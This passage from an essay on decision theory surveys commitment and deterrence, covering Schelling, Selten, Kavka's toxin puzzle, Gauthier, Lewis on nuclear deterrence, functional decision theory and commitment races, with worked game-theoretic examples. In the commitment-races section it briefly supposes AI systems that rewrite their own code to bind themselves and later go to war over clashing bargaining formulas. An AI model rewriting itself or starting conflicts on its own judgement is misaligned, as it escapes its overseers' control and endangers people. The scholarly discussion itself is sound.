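One of his devices is a bet with a third party, which works well in the used-car sale, where the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Suppose the buyer signs an enforceable contract to pay a stranger $3,000 if he ever gives more than $5,300 for this car. At a price of $5,500 he would gain $2,500 on the car and lose $3,000 on the contract, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller has read the contract, she can choose only between a gain of $300 and no sale. The buyer doesn't expect to ever pay the stranger.

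The contract works only if the seller learns of it before she binds herself to a price of her own and believes that the stranger would collect. A contract with a friend who would let the buyer off would not work. The buyer can also commit by sending a delegate who has no authority to go above $5,300 and cannot reach the buyer to ask for more. An army that burns the bridge behind it commits itself in a similar way, since it can no longer retreat.

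In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) credits Schelling and others with observing that someone trying to deter an opponent may do better by being irrational, having fewer options, or lacking relevant information. For example, a threat cannot influence someone who never receives it, and a small country irrational enough to resist any invasion, even suicidally, may never have to resist one.

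None of these devices, apart from irrationality, requires an unusual theory of rational choice. The buyer who refuses to pay $5,500 is choosing the best act open to him, given the contract. Once the device is in place, act-level reasoning is enough, and the seller can predict what the buyer will do without knowing which theory of rational choice he accepts. The view also explains why people spend money on lawyers, bonds and garrisons. Much of that spending would be wasteful if good reasoning could bind people equally well. A policy-level theorist can answer that few people reason so reliably, and fewer can prove to an opponent that they do.

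### Working a threat backwards

In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten first made it a formal requirement that a threat be worth carrying out. The requirement is easiest to see in a game with two moves. A Challenger decides whether to attack. If it does, a Defender decides whether to fight or back down. The Defender has already announced that it will fight. The payoffs below are invented, and both sides know them.

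| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the Defender backs down | 5 | −5 |
| Attack, and the Defender fights | −20 | −10 |

Backward induction means solving the last decision before the earlier ones:

1. Suppose the attack has happened. The Defender gets −10 by fighting and −5 by backing down, so it backs down.
2. The Challenger can work this out. It therefore expects 5 from attacking and 0 from holding off, so it attacks.
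3. The Defender ends up with −5, and its announcement has made no difference.

The game has another Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side could gain by departing alone. In this one, the Challenger never attacks, and the Defender would fight if attacked. The Challenger does best to hold off because the Defender would fight, and the Defender loses nothing by its plan because no attack comes. Selten objected that this equilibrium depends on a plan the Defender would abandon if it ever had to act on it. He required the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that begins at some decision and runs to the end, including parts the players never reach. This requirement is called subgame perfection. "Fight if attacked" fails it because, in the subgame that begins after an attack, the Defender's payoff from fighting is 5 lower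 than its payoff from backing down.

Suppose that, before the Challenger decides whether to attack, the Defender can post a bond worth 6 that it forfeits if it backs down. After an attack, backing down would then leave the Defender with −11 and fighting would leave it with −10, so it would fight. The Challenger foresees that attacking would lead to a loss of 20, so it doesn't attack, and the Defender keeps its bond and gets 0. The same threat now passes Selten's test because the bond has changed the payoffs.

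Deterrence also doesn't require the Challenger to be certain that the Defender will fight. If the Challenger thinks the probability is q, attacking is worth 5 × (1 − q) − 20 × q, or 5 − 25q, which is negative when q is above one fifth. A Defender that can't make fighting certain can therefore still deter an attack by creating a one-in-four risk that events get out of its control and lead to a fight. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

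Zagare's *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now* (2013) defends a theory of international conflict built from games of this kind. When both sides know the payoffs, deterrence succeeds only if the threatened response would hurt the attacker and the defender would prefer war to backing down. Zagare finds support in an older collection of case histories of international crises. On his reading, deterrence tended to fail when both sides preferred backing down to fighting, as in Chicken, and to succeed when both preferred fighting. This is some evidence for Selten's requirement, but scholars have to infer a government's preferences partly from its actions, so a government that backed down will tend to look as if it preferred to.

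Amadae's *Deterrence* (2015) describes how one government responded to the same difficulty. Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower relied on a threat to destroy the other if deterrence failed, when doing so could serve no purpose. According to Amadae, President Jimmy Carter made the problem worse because he was so scrupulous that nobody could believe he would order massive retaliation. In 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, which prepared the United States to fight and prevail in a prolonged nuclear war. Amadae argues that strategists who accepted orthodox game theory were bound to adopt this policy, because a government might have a reason to carry out a threat to fight for some advantage. The political scientist Brian Auten instead attributes the president's change of mind to what his team learned in office about the balance of power. On either account, the United States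 tried to make its threat more credible by changing what it would gain from carrying it out.

Step 1 of the calculation assumes that the Defender decides afresh after the attack, which a policy-level theorist will not grant. An agent that ranks policies compares "fight if attacked", which brings 0 if the Challenger can foresee it, with "back down if attacked", which brings −5, and keeps the better policy. Backward induction therefore shows only that agents who always reconsider will back down. Those who think that a commitment must be made ask in reply what would move a Defender with no bond and no delegate to choose −10 over −5 once the missiles have landed.

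### Intentions and reasons to act

An obvious way for the Defender to commit itself is to resolve now, sincerely, to fight. The philosopher Gregory Kavka spent much of two papers explaining why this is harder than it sounds.

Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. It cannot safely bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose the bluff. It also knows that if the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people without serving any purpose that could justify the deaths. The harm it threatens is at most slightly greater than the harm it hopes to prevent, and the intention to retaliate would very likely prevent the attack. Kavka derives three paradoxes from this case, which are mostly about morality but have counterparts about self-interest.

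It can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out. We ordinarily judge an intention by the act it aims at, which is why we condemn a man whose murder plan fails only because his victim dies of a heart attack first. That works because most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects the other side, and if it succeeds, the act never takes place. A nation's leaders can intend to retaliate without wanting to retaliate. They want to have the intention, and they accept a small risk of being attacked anyway.

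Yet a rational and good person cannot form this intention, because she believes she would have conclusive reasons against retaliating. If those reasons don't matter to her, she isn't good, and if they do but she is disposed to retaliate anyway, she isn't rational. She can swear to retaliate, but Kavka thinks this is only trying to form the intention. A vengeful person could form it easily. So in this situation being good prevents someone from doing the right thing.

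A good person may therefore have a duty to corrupt herself. She can't form the intention to retaliate just by deciding to have it, but she might start a process, such as a programme of re-education, that makes her vengeful by the time it matters. Strategists had already considered delegating retaliation to a machine or to someone known to be bent on punishment, and Kavka adds the option of delegating it to one's own future self. This is Schelling's method of binding oneself in advance, with a change of character instead of a contract.

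The usual objection is that bluffing would be easier. Kavka accepts that it generally would be, and that few real situations meet his conditions. He replies that someone can bluff while trying to become vengeful, and that with enough lives at stake even a small improvement in the odds matters a great deal. That reply is sound within the example, but the paradoxes still depend on the claim that opponents can tell a sincere threat from a bluff, which is plausible for neighbours and much less so for governments.

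Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, gives a case without the war or the moral questions. An eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you may then change your mind.

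You would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars if you had to drink to get it. But you won't have to, because the bank will have paid you or not by the afternoon. You know this now, so you expect not to drink and therefore don't intend to. Planning to form the intention and drop it after midnight fails for the same reason. Your son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests the kind of device Schelling would have recommended, such as arranging that if you don't drink, your assets go to your least favourite political party or a hitman shoots you. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to yourself might work, but only if you are one of the unusual people who never release themselves from one.

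Kavka concludes that we only partly control our intentions, because our reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, much as our evidence constrains what we can believe. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it, so you can't form the intention. If he is right, the commitment view follows almost immediately, because a Defender that knows it would have no reason to fight can't make itself intend to fight, and so needs the bond.

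The puzzle is strong evidence about people who know they will reconsider tomorrow, but it is weaker against an agent that really does follow policies. Such an agent sees that a policy of drinking brings a million dollars and a day of illness, while not drinking brings nothing. It adopts the policy of drinking, passes the scan, collects the money and drinks. Kavka rules out justifying the drinking as evidence of having won, by stipulating that you are the first person to get the offer or that past winners drank less often than past losers. But this agent drinks because that was its policy, and it could not have sincerely held the intention without the policy. Kavka would call its drinking irrational because he assumes that tomorrow's reasons come only from tomorrow's consequences, an assumption his opponents reject.

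### Whether a good plan makes its steps rational

The philosopher David Gauthier argued against this view for two decades. In a 1984 paper on deterrence, he held that if forming an intention is rational, so is acting on it. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) summarises the reasoning: intending to retaliate maximises expected utility, so the intention is rational, and its rationality carries over to the act, even though the act itself does not maximise expected utility.

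With the payoffs above, the Defender gets −5 if it makes no threat, because the Challenger will attack and the Defender will back down. If the Defender sincerely intends to fight, and deterrence fails with probability f, its expected payoff is −10f, so the intention is worth having whenever f is below one half. On Gauthier's 1984 view, it is rational for a Defender that formed the intention for this reason to fight if it is attacked anyway.

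Gauthier gave his fullest argument in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), for a gentler case in which two farmers would both gain by helping each other harvest. One farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. He plans to sell up and retire to Florida after the harvest, so he has no reputation to protect, and he has no feelings about his neighbour. She will help him only if she believes he will help her in return, and she is a good judge of sincerity. Receiving help is worth $500 and giving it costs $200, so he gains $300 if both help, but would gain $500 if he took her help and left. If he always does what is best for him at the time, he will leave. Both can see this, so he harvests alone and gains nothing.

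Gauthier concludes that the farmer misunderstands his reasons. He should compare the whole courses of action that he can choose. Assuring her sincerely and then breaking his word would benefit him more than keeping it, but nobody can plan to do this, because intending to break one's word makes the assurance insincere. The best course he can choose is to assure her sincerely and then keep his word. That course includes helping her, so he has a reason to help.

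An objector might agree that the farmer has a reason to keep his word but say that a stronger reason will outweigh it when the time comes. Gauthier replies that a farmer who understood this would expect to break his word, so he could not give it sincerely today. The same problem arises if the reason to keep his word is stronger today than it will be next week, because a farmer who knows now how he will rightly weigh the reasons next week also knows now that he won't help. A different objection is that harvesting alone is the best that a rational person of his sort can do, as it might be for a person with a bad back. Gauthier thinks the comparison is mistaken, because a rational person can perform acts that her reasons do not support. Her rationality lies in how she chooses among the acts she can perform. He finds it troubling that someone should do worse by her own aim because she reasons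 correctly about it.

This shows that an act-level reasoner who knows she reasons this way cannot give sincere assurances, and that she is worse off as a result. It is less clear that it shows helping is rational. The farmer would benefit from believing that his reason to keep his word is the stronger one. Kavka's drinker would also benefit from believing that he will drink, but the million dollars is not evidence that he will. To infer that a reason is better because accepting it would benefit the agent, we need a further premise, that the right account of reasons must serve the agent's aims when she accepts it. Gauthier accepts this premise, but his critics don't. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that drinking is rational because intending to drink is, whether one argues as Gauthier does or treats the intention as a promise to oneself.

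Gauthier's argument is also weaker for threats than for assurances. The farmer who keeps his word is $300 better off than if he had never given it, and the toxin drinker is a million dollars ahead after a day of illness. A Defender that has to carry out its threat ends up with −10, when making no threat would have left it with −5. It can still argue that the threat was a good gamble, but the plan has left it worse off. Philosophers usually read the 1994 theory as supporting keeping assurances but not carrying out threats that have failed. That would be a considerable retreat from his 1984 position, and it would give up the part that matters most for deterrence.

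Brams and Kilgour, game theorists who model deterrence, thought the calculations in Gauthier's 1984 theory made sense only where a precommitment guarantees that the threatener will carry out the threat. The f in the calculation above is small only if the Challenger believes the threat, and in their view the Challenger needs a stronger reason to believe it than the Defender's opinion about what would be rational. Gauthier later allowed for agents whose dispositions others can partly read, but this helps only to the extent that others can actually read them.

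Edward McClennen proposed a related solution in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished three ways of handling a plan that one will later be tempted to drop, which the story of Ulysses and the Sirens illustrates. A myopic chooser sails towards the singing without considering how it will affect him. A sophisticated chooser foresees that he will steer for the rocks, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser decides to listen and sail on, and then does so because he decided to. He hears the same song as the sophisticated chooser without needing to be restrained, and McClennen took this as a reason to think resolute choice rational.

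One good reason to want to be resolute is that a person who can keep to a plan has no need of bonds or hitmen. Most people can do this when the temptation is small. But the Sirens distort Ulysses's judgement, whereas the farmer's judgement is clear when he considers leaving for Florida. Resisting a temptation that one will regret giving in to is easier to defend than resisting a calculation that one will still think correct next year. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises Gauthier and McClennen on the link between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it, and also questions Kavka's conclusions.

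McClennen's chooser has adopted a plan at some point, but the philosopher Christopher Meacham does not require even that. His rule is that one should act as one would have bound oneself to act, given the chance at the outset. A hitchhiker who never thought about the matter in the desert should still pay, because she would have signed a contract to do so if the driver had produced one. Meacham's rule comes close to Schmied's great commitment, but nobody has to make the commitment. Schelling takes the opposite view, that neither a contract somebody would have signed nor a bond somebody would have posted has any force.

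### Lewis on real nuclear deterrence

In *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin agrees with Gauthier that a legitimate threat needs no further justification when the time comes to carry it out. Others reasoned from the act to the intention. Anthony Kenny, for example, held that since nuclear retaliation would be wrong, intending it is wrong too. The philosopher David Lewis thought both inferences were mistaken.

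Lewis's *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) treats the intention to retaliate and the act of retaliating as separate things that happen at different times. Forming the intention can be right because it prevents a war, even if carrying it out can be wrong because it would only kill more people. Gauthier had said that nobody could consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Lewis answered that his two judgements were consistent because they were about different things. He added that, sadly, the right act of forming the intention might cause the wrong act of retaliating.

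That is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. It is less help to someone who has to carry out the plan, since she will know at every stage that she ought not to finish it. Lewis recognised that saying "I shall" isn't enough to form an intention. One has to acquire something that would motivate the act, and that looks like a desire. But if the retaliator now wants revenge, retaliating gets her something she wants, and Gauthier seems to be right after all. Lewis replied that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire doesn't fit with her other desires. How badly it fits depends on the person. A desire for revenge that grows out of love for her country, which Lewis thought nobody could neatly separate from vengefulness, may fit rather well, whereas one that somebody implants for the purpose fits badly.

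Lewis then argued that none of this applies to actual nuclear deterrence. He compared the paradox to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. Christians needn't decide whether accepting would make you a hero or a damned soul, because they believe the Devil has no power to save anyone. The nuclear paradox similarly requires a commander who knows that only vengeance is left, and Lewis thought no commander could know this. After a large attack, a president would know roughly where some of the bombs had exploded, but not how many people had survived, what weapons the enemy still had, or whether fallout or anarchy would kill the survivors. Surrender might be best. A counterattack would be a terrible gamble, but it might be the right choice because it could destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired or stop the war.

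So the people in the missile fields can intend to carry out only the retaliation, if any, that would be right when the time came. They don't have to corrupt themselves or follow a policy against their own judgement. Lewis thought this provided "deterrence galore", because even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would do dreadful damage, and the enemy could never be sure that an angry president would stop there. The United States had deterred Stalin with a far smaller arsenal.

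In terms of the two-move game, Lewis is disputing the payoffs, because nobody could know the Defender's −10 and −5 after a nuclear attack. If fighting has even a fair chance of being the better choice, the Challenger can't be confident of getting its 5, and a one-in-five chance of war was enough to deter it. The threat then passes something like Selten's test without a bond.

Lewis's reply depends, as he said, on the factual premise that intending only useful retaliation is frightening enough. He could point to decades without a nuclear war, but rival explanations fit those decades equally well, since the superpowers also had elaborate war plans, delegates and soldiers placed in harm's way. Kenny and Kavka objected that the lower levels of escalation are safe only because there is a threat of pure vengeance at the highest level. Lewis answered that a president could not recognise an all-out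 attack even while suffering one. That may be true of nuclear war, but with most threats people can see well enough what they would lose by carrying them out. For example, if Bob has taken something small, Alice knows that she would lose more by hunting him down than she would gain.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

The dispute now centres on the bomb puzzle, which the philosopher William MacAskill devised as an objection to functional decision theory. The puzzle involves only an agent who believes the note and can avoid the bomb for $100, whereas the ransomware story that defenders put in its place involves criminals.

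If the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, an agent who values her life at a trillion dollars loses on average a trillionth of a dollar by a policy of taking the left-hand box, and $100 by a policy of taking the right-hand one. Those who judge the act think these averages are irrelevant because they describe what an agent could expect before the predictor made her forecast. An agent who has read the note is, on their view, no longer uncertain about anything that matters.

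Schwarz makes the same objection with smaller stakes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a victim can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who would pay. The victim is certain she will never face a similar situation again, and refusing would send no message to anyone. Schwarz says that of course she should pay. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asks, arguing that she is already being blackmailed and cannot now choose not to be.

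In the comments on his post, one defender argued that if the blackmailer never errs, a victim who refuses would never have received the demand, so the case in which refusing ruins her is contradictory and shouldn't count against the policy. But Schwarz had allowed for errors, which removes the contradiction. Another defence is that the person reading the demand can't tell whether she is real or only a figure in the blackmailer's forecast, and that if she is only a figure, refusing will save the real victim. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real. His reply has some force, because a blackmailer can forecast well from gossip or past behaviour, without simulating anyone who could wonder whether she is real.

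Schwarz grants that policy-level agents often end up richer than other agents, but thinks a better test is to put both kinds of agent in the same decision problem, however it arose, and see which does better. By that test, the agent who pays $1 does better than the agent who accepts ruin. A defender of policies will reply that this test leaves out the main benefit of a policy, which is avoiding the problem altogether. Each side's test favours its own theory, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The defenders' test is also harder to apply because it lacks a definition of when two reasoners run the same algorithm.

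Schwarz also offers the commitment view an answer to what would move a Defender to fight. An engineer could make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants and leaving its decision theory alone. If the agent is proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to giving in, refusing is the best act, judged entirely by its consequences. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given us this kind of pride. Such an agent needs no contract and no belief that policies bind. Like Kavka's vengeful retaliator, it has a character that opponents can learn about, and it didn't have to corrupt itself to get it. The drawback is that the agent will also refuse when the blackmailer has misjudged it and ruin is certain. If it is proud enough, it too will die over $100, though it will prefer this to giving in.

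Armstrong replies to the critics that the word "rational" does not settle whether we should judge the act or the policy. If we define it to apply to acts, MacAskill is right that the agent who takes the left-hand box is irrational, but if we define it to apply to policies, she is rational and unlucky. The choice of definition doesn't change what happens to her or how often it happens. This seems correct, and it makes the dispute somewhat less sharp, because Schwarz and Lewis both accept that a disposition can be worth having even when it leads to an act they would call wrong.

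A practical disagreement remains over whether someone who expects to face extortion should spend money on a bond, a delegate or an insurance contract that forbids payment, or rely on her resolve to refuse. If she would reconsider on seeing the encrypted data, only such a device will stop her from paying. Otherwise, its only use is to give the extortionist evidence he can check that she will refuse.

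## The view that policy choice breaks down when both sides do it

Some decision theorists accept that an agent can bind herself by resolve alone, and that she should do so when whatever she faces responds to her policy in a fixed way. They agree with the policy-level answers to Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and XOR blackmail. But they doubt that this reasoning works against an opponent who reasons as she does, because each side's best policy then depends on the other's, and neither side can decide what to do by ranking policies from an earlier standpoint. They worry that both sides would carry out their threats, whereas Selten worried that a Defender would not carry out its threat after an attack.

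### Two requirements on a strategy

The philosopher Allan Gibbard isolated the difficulty in a short reply to McClennen, the defender of resolute choice. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, considers a player who is sure that her opponent will foresee her choice. Both are rational and both can work out the right theory of how to play, so whatever she concludes, he will have concluded that she would. McClennen thought this assumption must be wrong, because a player who made it would simply pick the strategy she most wanted her opponent to foresee. Gibbard agreed that choosing this way is foolish but denied that the assumption leads to it. He distinguished two requirements that a strategy X might have to meet:

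- **Standard:** X does at least as well against the best reply to X as any other strategy would do against that same reply.
- **"Silly":** X does at least as well against the best reply to X as any other strategy Y would do against the best reply to Y.

A version of Chicken illustrates the difference. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets +1.

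| Strategy | Other driver's best reply | Payoff against that reply | Payoff from switching while the reply stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Swerve | +1 | 0 |
| Swerve | Straight | −1 | −10 |

A driver who follows the silly requirement compares the two numbers in the third column. Since +1 is better than −1, she drives straight. The other driver reasons the same way, and they crash. A driver who follows the standard requirement compares the last two numbers in each row and finds that both strategies pass, so the requirement doesn't tell her which one to choose.

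Act-level reasoners are no better off, since they can't tell from the payoffs which of the two strategies to choose. So the example doesn't show that policy-level reasoning is worse than its rivals in Chicken, but it does count against the idea that the clear answers in Newcomb's problem carry over to Chicken.

The silly requirement is right for someone who actually moves first, or whose policy the other side can simulate before replying, like the responder who gets $9 from an act-level proposer. Using it when the other side isn't replying is a mistake.

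Gibbard traces the mistake to confusing two sentences. A driver may reasonably believe "if I am going to drive straight, he expects me to", because she trusts them both to find the rational choice, whatever it turns out to be. It doesn't follow that "if I were to drive straight, he would expect me to". If swerving is the rational choice, he expects her to swerve, and driving straight would surprise him.

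He compares this to the case of someone who is slow but reliable at arithmetic. She has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by ticking the correct total on a list. Since she always gets sums right, she can reasonably think that if she is going to tick $130, the total is $130. But she would be foolish to choose $130 on the grounds that it is more than $125.

Functional decision theorists would accept the second sentence when it is applied to Newcomb's predictor, whose forecast varies with the agent's decision. But two drivers can't both rely on it. If each believes "if I drive straight, the other will swerve" and acts on that belief, both drive straight and both beliefs are false.

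Gibbard concluded that the difficulty arises when an act is evidence about something it cannot affect, which can happen without a rational opponent. He imagined a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. The more likely someone makes it that she will smoke, the more likely she is to have the gene. If she decides to smoke, she has reason to refrain, and if she decides to refrain, she has reason to smoke. At some probability of smoking in between, the two look equally good. Genes like this are rare, but in a dispute with a good judge of character, one's choices are often evidence of what the other side already expects.

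### Robots that can read each other

Gibbard's second example shows that two agents can't always settle the matter by examining each other, however closely. In Ghana, girls play a game called ampeh, in which they clap, jump on two feet, and then jump on one. One girl tries to use the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Gibbard imagines two robots, Amma and Akua, who play ampeh and can read each other's programs. If Amma could work out Akua's choice in time, Amma would match it, and if Akua could work out Amma's in time, Akua would avoid it. They can't both succeed, so at least one robot fails to predict the other, even though it can read the other's whole program.

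A more powerful program could predict them both. But the same argument applies to that program and an opponent of its own, so Gibbard concludes that no program is ideally powerful. The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson had made a similar argument in 1966. The argument covers only programs that can't randomise. A robot with a truly random coin is safe from any predictor, and one that imitates randomness is safe as long as nobody more powerful can see how it does so.

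Randomising is less useful in Chicken than in ampeh because a driver who is going to drive straight wants the other driver to know, whereas ampeh players want to be unpredictable. No pair of jumps would satisfy both robots, but in Chicken neither driver has a reason to change if she drives straight and he swerves, or the reverse. Reading each other's minds doesn't determine which of these two outcomes they reach. If each driver tries to predict the other before deciding, neither may ever finish. She gains by thinking less than he does, because if she stops early and decides to drive straight, he can predict her and has to give way.

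Gibbard suspected that the correct theory of rationality might permit more than one choice. An opponent could then know that someone is rational, and know everything about her situation, without knowing what she will do. That avoids the paradox but leaves open whether a driver should swerve.

### Racing to commit

*The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses the advantage of deciding before thinking about the other side. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo thinks such races arise among agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls these agents bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation.

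Suppose a driver can throw her steering wheel out of the window in plain view. She has to decide before she knows whether the other driver has thrown out his. Let p be the probability that he has.

- If she commits blind, they crash with probability p, and otherwise he sees the wheel and swerves: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p.
- If she waits and looks, she swerves alone with probability p, and otherwise both swerve: (1 − p) × 0 − p × 1 = −p.

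Committing blind is better when 1 − 11p is greater than −p, which is when p is below 10%. This assumes that both will swerve if neither has committed. If she instead expects him to throw out his own wheel while she is looking, waiting gets her −1 in every case, so committing blind is better when p is below 2/11, or about 18%.

The other driver does the same calculation with his own estimate. Using the 10% limit, three pairs of estimates lead to three different outcomes.

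| Her estimate that he has committed | His estimate that she has | What happens | Her payoff, his payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Both commit and crash | −10, −10 |
| 5% | 15% | She commits and he swerves | +1, −1 |
| 15% | 15% | Both wait, then swerve | 0, 0 |

In the first row, each driver expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting. Both have done the arithmetic correctly and followed the best policy according to their own prior. The outcome depends on the probabilities they started with, as the researcher Martín Soto has also argued.

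If the drivers behave alike and have accurate estimates, each must commit exactly 10% of the time. They then crash once in a hundred meetings and average a payoff of −0.1 each. But at that rate, committing and waiting are equally good, so neither driver has a reason to choose that probability over any other. Gibbard's title refers to strategies like this, which are only weakly supported because their alternatives are just as good.

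Kokotajlo points out that coming "first" in a commitment race depends on whether the other side has learned of your commitment when it makes its own choice, rather than on clock time. If Bob works out in January that Alice will refuse to compromise in June, and adapts his plans, Alice has won the race even though she acts five months later. But if Alice commits on Monday and Bob commits on Tuesday without having heard, neither has come first in this sense, and they are in the same position as two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

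On this account, reasoning about an opponent is a way of learning what he will do, and may lead to giving in to him. Nobody can think through every consequence of a commitment before making it, so each side has to decide how long to think. Thinking longer would produce wiser commitments, and both sides would gain if both did so, but each is tempted to stop sooner. Becoming updateless is an extreme case because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. Schmied's great commitment has the same attraction and danger. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he hadn't really been able to bind himself.

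Commitments can also collide when they aren't aggressive. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies, but adopt different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, they go to war because each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying.

In 1984, Derek Parfit described two people who share an island. One always carries out his threats and has a bomb that could destroy the island, so the other works as his slave. She ends her slavery by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and he can see that she has changed. One day he forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless she gives him a coconut. She refuses, and he kills them both. Parfit thought it was rational for her to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it over the coconut. Those who rank policies would disagree that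 the refusal was irrational. On either view, both people had good reason to acquire their dispositions, yet one moment of forgetfulness was enough for acting on them to kill them both.

An obvious objection is that such disasters are rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program might only have to change its code, and could prove to others that it had done so. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights happen among people too, especially where no authority can stop them. He was not certain that the problem would be serious. The Chicken calculation supports his claim that sensible agents can race to commit, but it depends on the assumption that a driver who sees a commitment will swerve.

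### Deadlock between ordinary bargainers

Economists had found a similar problem without any help from updateless agents. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled two people who try to commit themselves and may later regret it:

1. Each announces the share she insists on, without knowing what the other will announce.
2. If the demands are compatible, they have a deal. If they are incompatible, each privately learns what backing down would cost her. For a union leader, this might be her standing with her members.
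3. Each then decides whether to stick to her demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, they get no deal.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that, in this model, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement when backing down is unlikely to carry a large penalty. This is surprising because one might expect bargainers to agree more reliably when they can probably back down without much loss.

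A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two people are dividing $100, and each may commit to demanding $70. If neither commits, they get $50 each. If only one commits, she gets $70 and the other gets $30. If both commit, each has a 90% chance of being able to back down at no cost and a 10% chance of being unable to back down. They get $50 each if both back down and nothing if neither does. If only one backs down, she gets $30 and the other gets $70.

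Let s be the probability that the other person sticks. Someone who can back down expects 30s + 50(1 − s) from backing down and 70(1 − s) from sticking, so backing down is better only if s is above 40%. If everyone backed down whenever they could, s would be 10%, and sticking would be better. Two people who behave alike therefore have to stick a third of the time even when they can back down, which raises s to 40%. They both stick in 16% of cases, and each averages $42. Both would have been better off if neither had committed. But each does better by committing, whatever the other does, because she averages $42 instead of $30 if the other commits and gets $70 instead of $50 if the other doesn't.

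These bargainers choose the best act at every step, so policy-level reasoning can't be causing their deadlock. Giving both sides a way to commit is enough to cause it, if neither knows how firmly the other is bound. This is a problem for the view that commitments must be made with bonds or contracts, because two sides can also use those to bind themselves to incompatible demands.

The problem remains even when commitments never fail. In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008), both sides can make a binding commitment at a small cost. Discarding every strategy that a rational player would rule out leaves three outcomes. In two of them, one side takes everything, and in the third, conflict is very likely. The model doesn't determine which of these the bargainers should expect.

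Laboratory subjects do considerably better. A reader of Kokotajlo's post had suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold to counter an opponent who throws out his steering wheel. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested a similar choice not to look with students in Copenhagen. Pairs divided 100 points, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. Player B first chose whether he would see player A's demand before making his own. A learned of this choice and then made his demand. If B looks, he can only take what A has left or leave both with nothing, so he should prefer not to look.

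Fewer than 40% of B players chose the blindfold at first, but over 85% did by the end of 15 rounds. Blindfolded players averaged 46.3 points, compared with 31.2 for those who looked. When A couldn't find out whether B had looked, only about 18% of B players chose the blindfold. So people do learn to limit what they know about the other side's demand, mainly where it gives them an advantage.

But they seldom crashed. When B was blindfolded and couldn't see A's demand, both players asked for 50 points nearly 90% of the time, and pairs earned 92.4% of the available points. Pairs in which B couldn't choose the blindfold, and so always saw A's demand, earned 83.5%, largely because B players spoiled deals when they considered A's demand greedy.

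*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested binding commitments in an experiment where 288 students in Jena divided €12 in each of 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. In one version, proposer and responder simultaneously made binding commitments to a minimum share. If their demands were incompatible, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. No responder demanded €10, although self-interested players might be expected to leave the proposer with only €2, because she gains nothing by committing and does best to wait and offer whatever the responder demands. Responders' demands clustered around an even split, and so did those of proposers, who had no selfish reason to commit. In late rounds, players reached agreement almost every time, far more reliably than in an ordinary ultimatum game.

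Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders committed in the same way whether or not they knew that the proposer had already committed. Kokotajlo's cowards, by contrast, would have asked for less once they knew of the proposer's commitment.

These results are good evidence that people who can bind themselves simultaneously don't always end up in deadlock, but weaker evidence about wage talks or border disputes. Everyone in the laboratory knew the size of the sum, could see that half of it was an obvious place to meet, and had up to 16 rounds to learn. When two sides disagree about what they are dividing, each may commit to a share that it considers half but the other does not.

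### Where updateless choice gives an answer

The researcher Vladimir Slepnev tried to work out which games updateless reasoning can solve. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a forum post on updateless decision theory, he observes that such reasoning works whenever all players have the same utility function. The plan that is best for all then gives everyone the highest expected utility available, so nobody can do better by departing from it, and the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

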